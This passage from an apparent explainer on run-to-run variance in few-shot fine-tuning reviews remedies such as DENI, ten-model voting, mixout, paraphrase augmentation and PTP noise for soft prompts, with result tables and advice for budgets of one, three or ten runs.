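Adding paraphrases of the labelled examples makes it harder for the model to rely on accidental phrasing. The paraphrases add no new cases, and one that changes the meaning can make the label wrong.

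### A method that perturbs, merges and votes

In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness*, Pecher and colleagues compared these remedies on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, testing each remedy with full fine-tuning, LoRA, IA3 and UniPELT. They used the same seven datasets, 1,000 labelled examples and 20 seeds as in their runs without the remedies.

They also introduced a method of their own, Delayed Ensemble with Noisy Interpolation (DENI), which tries to get the benefit of an ensemble without training ten models from the start. An ordinary run in these experiments takes 1,250 steps, and DENI divides them as follows:

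1. Train one model for 375 steps.
2. Make about ten copies, and add random noise to their newly initialised parameters.
3. Train the copies for 125 steps, then average their weights into one model.
4. Train this model for 125 steps, then repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Train the merged model alone until step 1,125.
6. Make noisy copies again, train them for the last 125 steps and let them vote on each test example.

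A single model trains for 70 per cent of the steps, then ten copies of it each train for the remaining 30 per cent, which takes as much compute as 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.7 ordinary runs. Because the copies start from the same partly trained model and train only briefly, their weights should stay close enough to average. Pecher and colleagues add noise only to the new parameters because, when they added it to every layer, slightly too much broke the model and slightly too little had almost no effect.

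The table shows four of the settings. "Longer training" means 20 epochs with warm-up and a corrected optimiser, and costs are in ordinary runs.

| Remedy | Cost | BERT, LoRA, MRPC | RoBERTa, IA3, MRPC | ALBERT, LoRA, SNIPS | ALBERT, UniPELT, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 61.7 ± 6.4 | 58.6 ± 4.5 | 87.1 ± 27.9 | 51.5 ± 6.7 |
| Longer training | 2 | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 8.3 | 96.2 ± 3.9 | 69.9 ± 8.1 |
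| Noise on inputs | 1 | 65.0 ± 1.3 | 56.4 ± 5.7 | 87.7 ± 28.0 | 66.4 ± 7.1 |
| Noise on weights | 1 | 64.3 ± 3.9 | 49.5 ± 13.0 | 89.0 ± 22.8 | 73.5 ± 7.7 |
| Weight averaging | 1.75 | 63.3 ± 9.0 | 52.7 ± 12.0 | 83.4 ± 33.5 | 74.0 ± 6.7 |
| Mixout | 1 | 64.3 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 7.7 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 72.9 ± 5.8 |
| One paraphrase each | 2.4 | 64.2 ± 5.0 | 56.5 ± 4.4 | 87.8 ± 28.0 | 82.7 ± 2.4 |
| Two paraphrases each | 3.6 | 64.7 ± 1.4 | 58.0 ± 1.3 | 92.7 ± 20.1 | 81.6 ± 2.3 |
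| Ten-model vote | 10 | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 57.7 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 1.3 |
| DENI | 3.7 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 62.4 ± 0.5 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 85.5 ± 0.9 |

For LoRA with BERT on MRPC, both the ten-model vote and DENI brought the deviation below one point. DENI has a slightly higher average and uses about a third of the training compute, but the difference between their deviations could be due to chance. Without any of these methods, the deviation was 6.4, probably because one of the 20 runs failed. The small deviations for methods that need less compute, such as input noise, may therefore only mean that no run happened to fail.

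Voting is the most dependable of the established remedies. Across three models, seven datasets and three parameter-efficient methods, it lowered the deviation in 62 of 63 combinations and raised the average in 61. Mixout lowered the deviation in only 34, which is close to chance.

Mixout badly hurt RoBERTa tuned with IA3. On MRPC, the average F1 was 33.2 ± 7.7, and Pecher and colleagues confirm that every run failed. A model that gives every pair the same label scores about 40 or 25, depending on the label, so the result matches a roughly even mixture of the two. Adding noise to the weights can also cause failures. On AG News, it changed the score for the same setup from 85.0 ± 0.6 to 80.9 ± 15.8.

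Paraphrasing helped most when few parameters were trainable. With IA3 and BERT on CoLA, one paraphrase per example raised the score from 73.6 to 76.0, the same as the ten-model vote, with a quarter of the compute. With UniPELT on MRPC, paraphrasing lowered the average score for all three models. Pecher and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten paraphrases of each example, but scores usually fell when they used more than two. On CoLA, about 10 per cent of the paraphrases of ungrammatical sentences were grammatical and so had the wrong label.

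### Steadier or better

Pecher and colleagues tested the two parts of DENI separately. When they fully fine-tuned BERT on MRPC, runs with neither part scored 62.7 ± 1.5. The final vote alone mainly reduced the spread, giving 63.7 ± 0.6. The rounds of noise and merging alone raised the score to 65.4 ± 1.6 without reducing the spread. Using both parts gave 66.7 ± 0.6.

On RoBERTa with IA3, the ten-model vote reduced the deviation from 4.5 to 1.9 but also lowered the average by 0.9 points, so reporting only the deviation would make the vote look better than it was.

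Poor average results can also reflect the typical run rather than a few bad ones. Alderete and colleagues dropped the best fifth and the worst fifth of the seeds from the LoRA experiments on prompt safety at the first learning rates. At least 76 per cent of the gap remained in each of the three settings where LoRA trailed full fine-tuning. Removing failed runs would have done little to close the gap in these settings, whereas a lower learning rate closed it in the setting covered earlier.

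It is unclear why DENI works so well on ALBERT. With LoRA on SST-2, untreated runs scored 72.7 ± 21.7, which suggests that about a quarter of them collapsed. DENI's final vote alone scored 86.2 ± 0.5, even though it trains one ordinary model for 90 per cent of the steps before copying it. If a quarter of those models had collapsed, the chance of 20 runs without a failure would be about 0.3 per cent. The late noise might have recovered the collapsed models, but repeatedly adding noise to the weights during training left SST-2 at 74.2 ± 21.4. DENI's advantage on unstable models needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

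The remedies brought larger gains when there was less data, at least for BERT with full fine-tuning on TREC. With 30 examples per class, the best remedy raised the score from about 60 to 80 and cut the deviation from 4.3 to 0.5. With five per class, the deviation was still 2.1 with DENI and 3.4 with a ten-model vote.

### When most members have collapsed

Voting can't fix an ensemble if most of its members give every text the same label. For ALBERT with IA3 on CoLA, single runs scored 54.9 ± 13.1 and ten-model ensembles scored 54.8 ± 11.4. The single-run figures would result if half the runs scored 68 and the other half scored 41, which is roughly the score for calling every sentence acceptable.

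ALBERT with UniPELT on TREC had a lower average, 51.5, but voting raised it to 84.5. The runs were weak but had apparently learned different parts of the task, so the right label could still win most votes.

The next table gives the chance that an ensemble fails, assuming a two-class task in which runs collapse independently and always to the same label. In the first two columns of results, all runs vote, and the ensemble fails if most have collapsed. In the last column, collapsed runs do not vote, so the ensemble fails only if all three runs have collapsed.

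| Share of runs that collapse | Three runs, all vote | Nine runs, all vote | Three runs, collapsed ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 34% |

When more than 50 per cent of runs collapse, adding more voters makes the result worse. Removing failed runs before voting helps far more, and the training loss and a count of the predicted labels are enough to identify those runs.

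Soft voting also offers some protection against failed runs. A run that never started learning usually gives both labels a probability near one half. If two such runs give the right label 0.48 and a working run gives it 0.95, the average is 0.64 and soft voting picks the right label, while a hard vote would pick the wrong one by two to one. The check for collapse is still needed, because a run that diverged may give the wrong label a high probability.

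### Noise for soft prompts

*PTP* (Chen, Huang and Cheng, 2023) presents a noise method for prompt tuning. Its plots of the loss of an ordinary soft prompt show sharp peaks, where a small change to the input raises the loss steeply. The method updates the prompt on each batch as usual, then alters the batch and updates the prompt again with the same labels.

They tried four alterations: adding random noise to a few word embeddings, masking random words, replacing words with near-synonyms chosen to raise the loss, and shifting the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss most. The table gives the reported variance over five seeds with 32 training examples.

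| Alteration | RTE | WSC | WiC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Masked words | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Worst-case shift | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

If these figures are variances, the drop on RTE from 1.89 to 0.35 means the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 0.6. Five runs on a single task are too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance, but the agreement across four tasks makes a real effect much more likely. The worst-case shift also raised the average few-shot score by 2.3 points.

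These few-shot runs trained the whole ALBERT model along with the prompt, so they are not evidence about parameter-efficient tuning. The variance also fell on all eight SuperGLUE tasks with full training sets and a frozen BERT-large. But the method makes two updates per batch instead of one, and longer training alone often reduces variance. A baseline with twice as many steps would have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the extra updates.

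The size of the noise matters. On the reading-comprehension task MultiRC with few examples, the baseline scored 75.0. Adding noise to five embeddings raised the score to 78.1 at a setting of 0.001 but lowered it to 74.3 at 0.01. Someone with 32 validation examples would struggle to tell those settings apart.

### With one, three or ten runs

If there is only enough computing time for one run, any spare time is best spent on a longer schedule with warm-up, then on checking whether the run collapsed. Adding one paraphrase of each example is worth trying with IA3 or a small model, provided that someone reads a sample to confirm that the labels are still correct. Mixout, added noise and weight averaging within the run were too erratic in these tests to be relied on to prevent a bad run.

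With three runs, it makes sense to vary both the starting values and the data order, discard any collapsed run and average the probabilities of the rest. If two of the three collapse, the learning rate is the first thing to check. If only one LoRA model can be deployed, averaging the products BA is a reasonable alternative, but the result should be checked on held-out examples because none of these studies tested it with few labels. DENI did better than a ten-model vote in most published comparisons, but it takes slightly more compute than three runs and has more settings to tune.

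With ten runs, a sensible split is to use about half to find a learning rate at which runs rarely fail, and the other half to train a five-model ensemble. If the learning rate is already reliable, all ten can go into the ensemble, although the last five will add little. An ensemble of ten runs still gives only one result, so reporting how much such ensembles vary requires training several, or at least comparing separate groups of three or five from the same runs.
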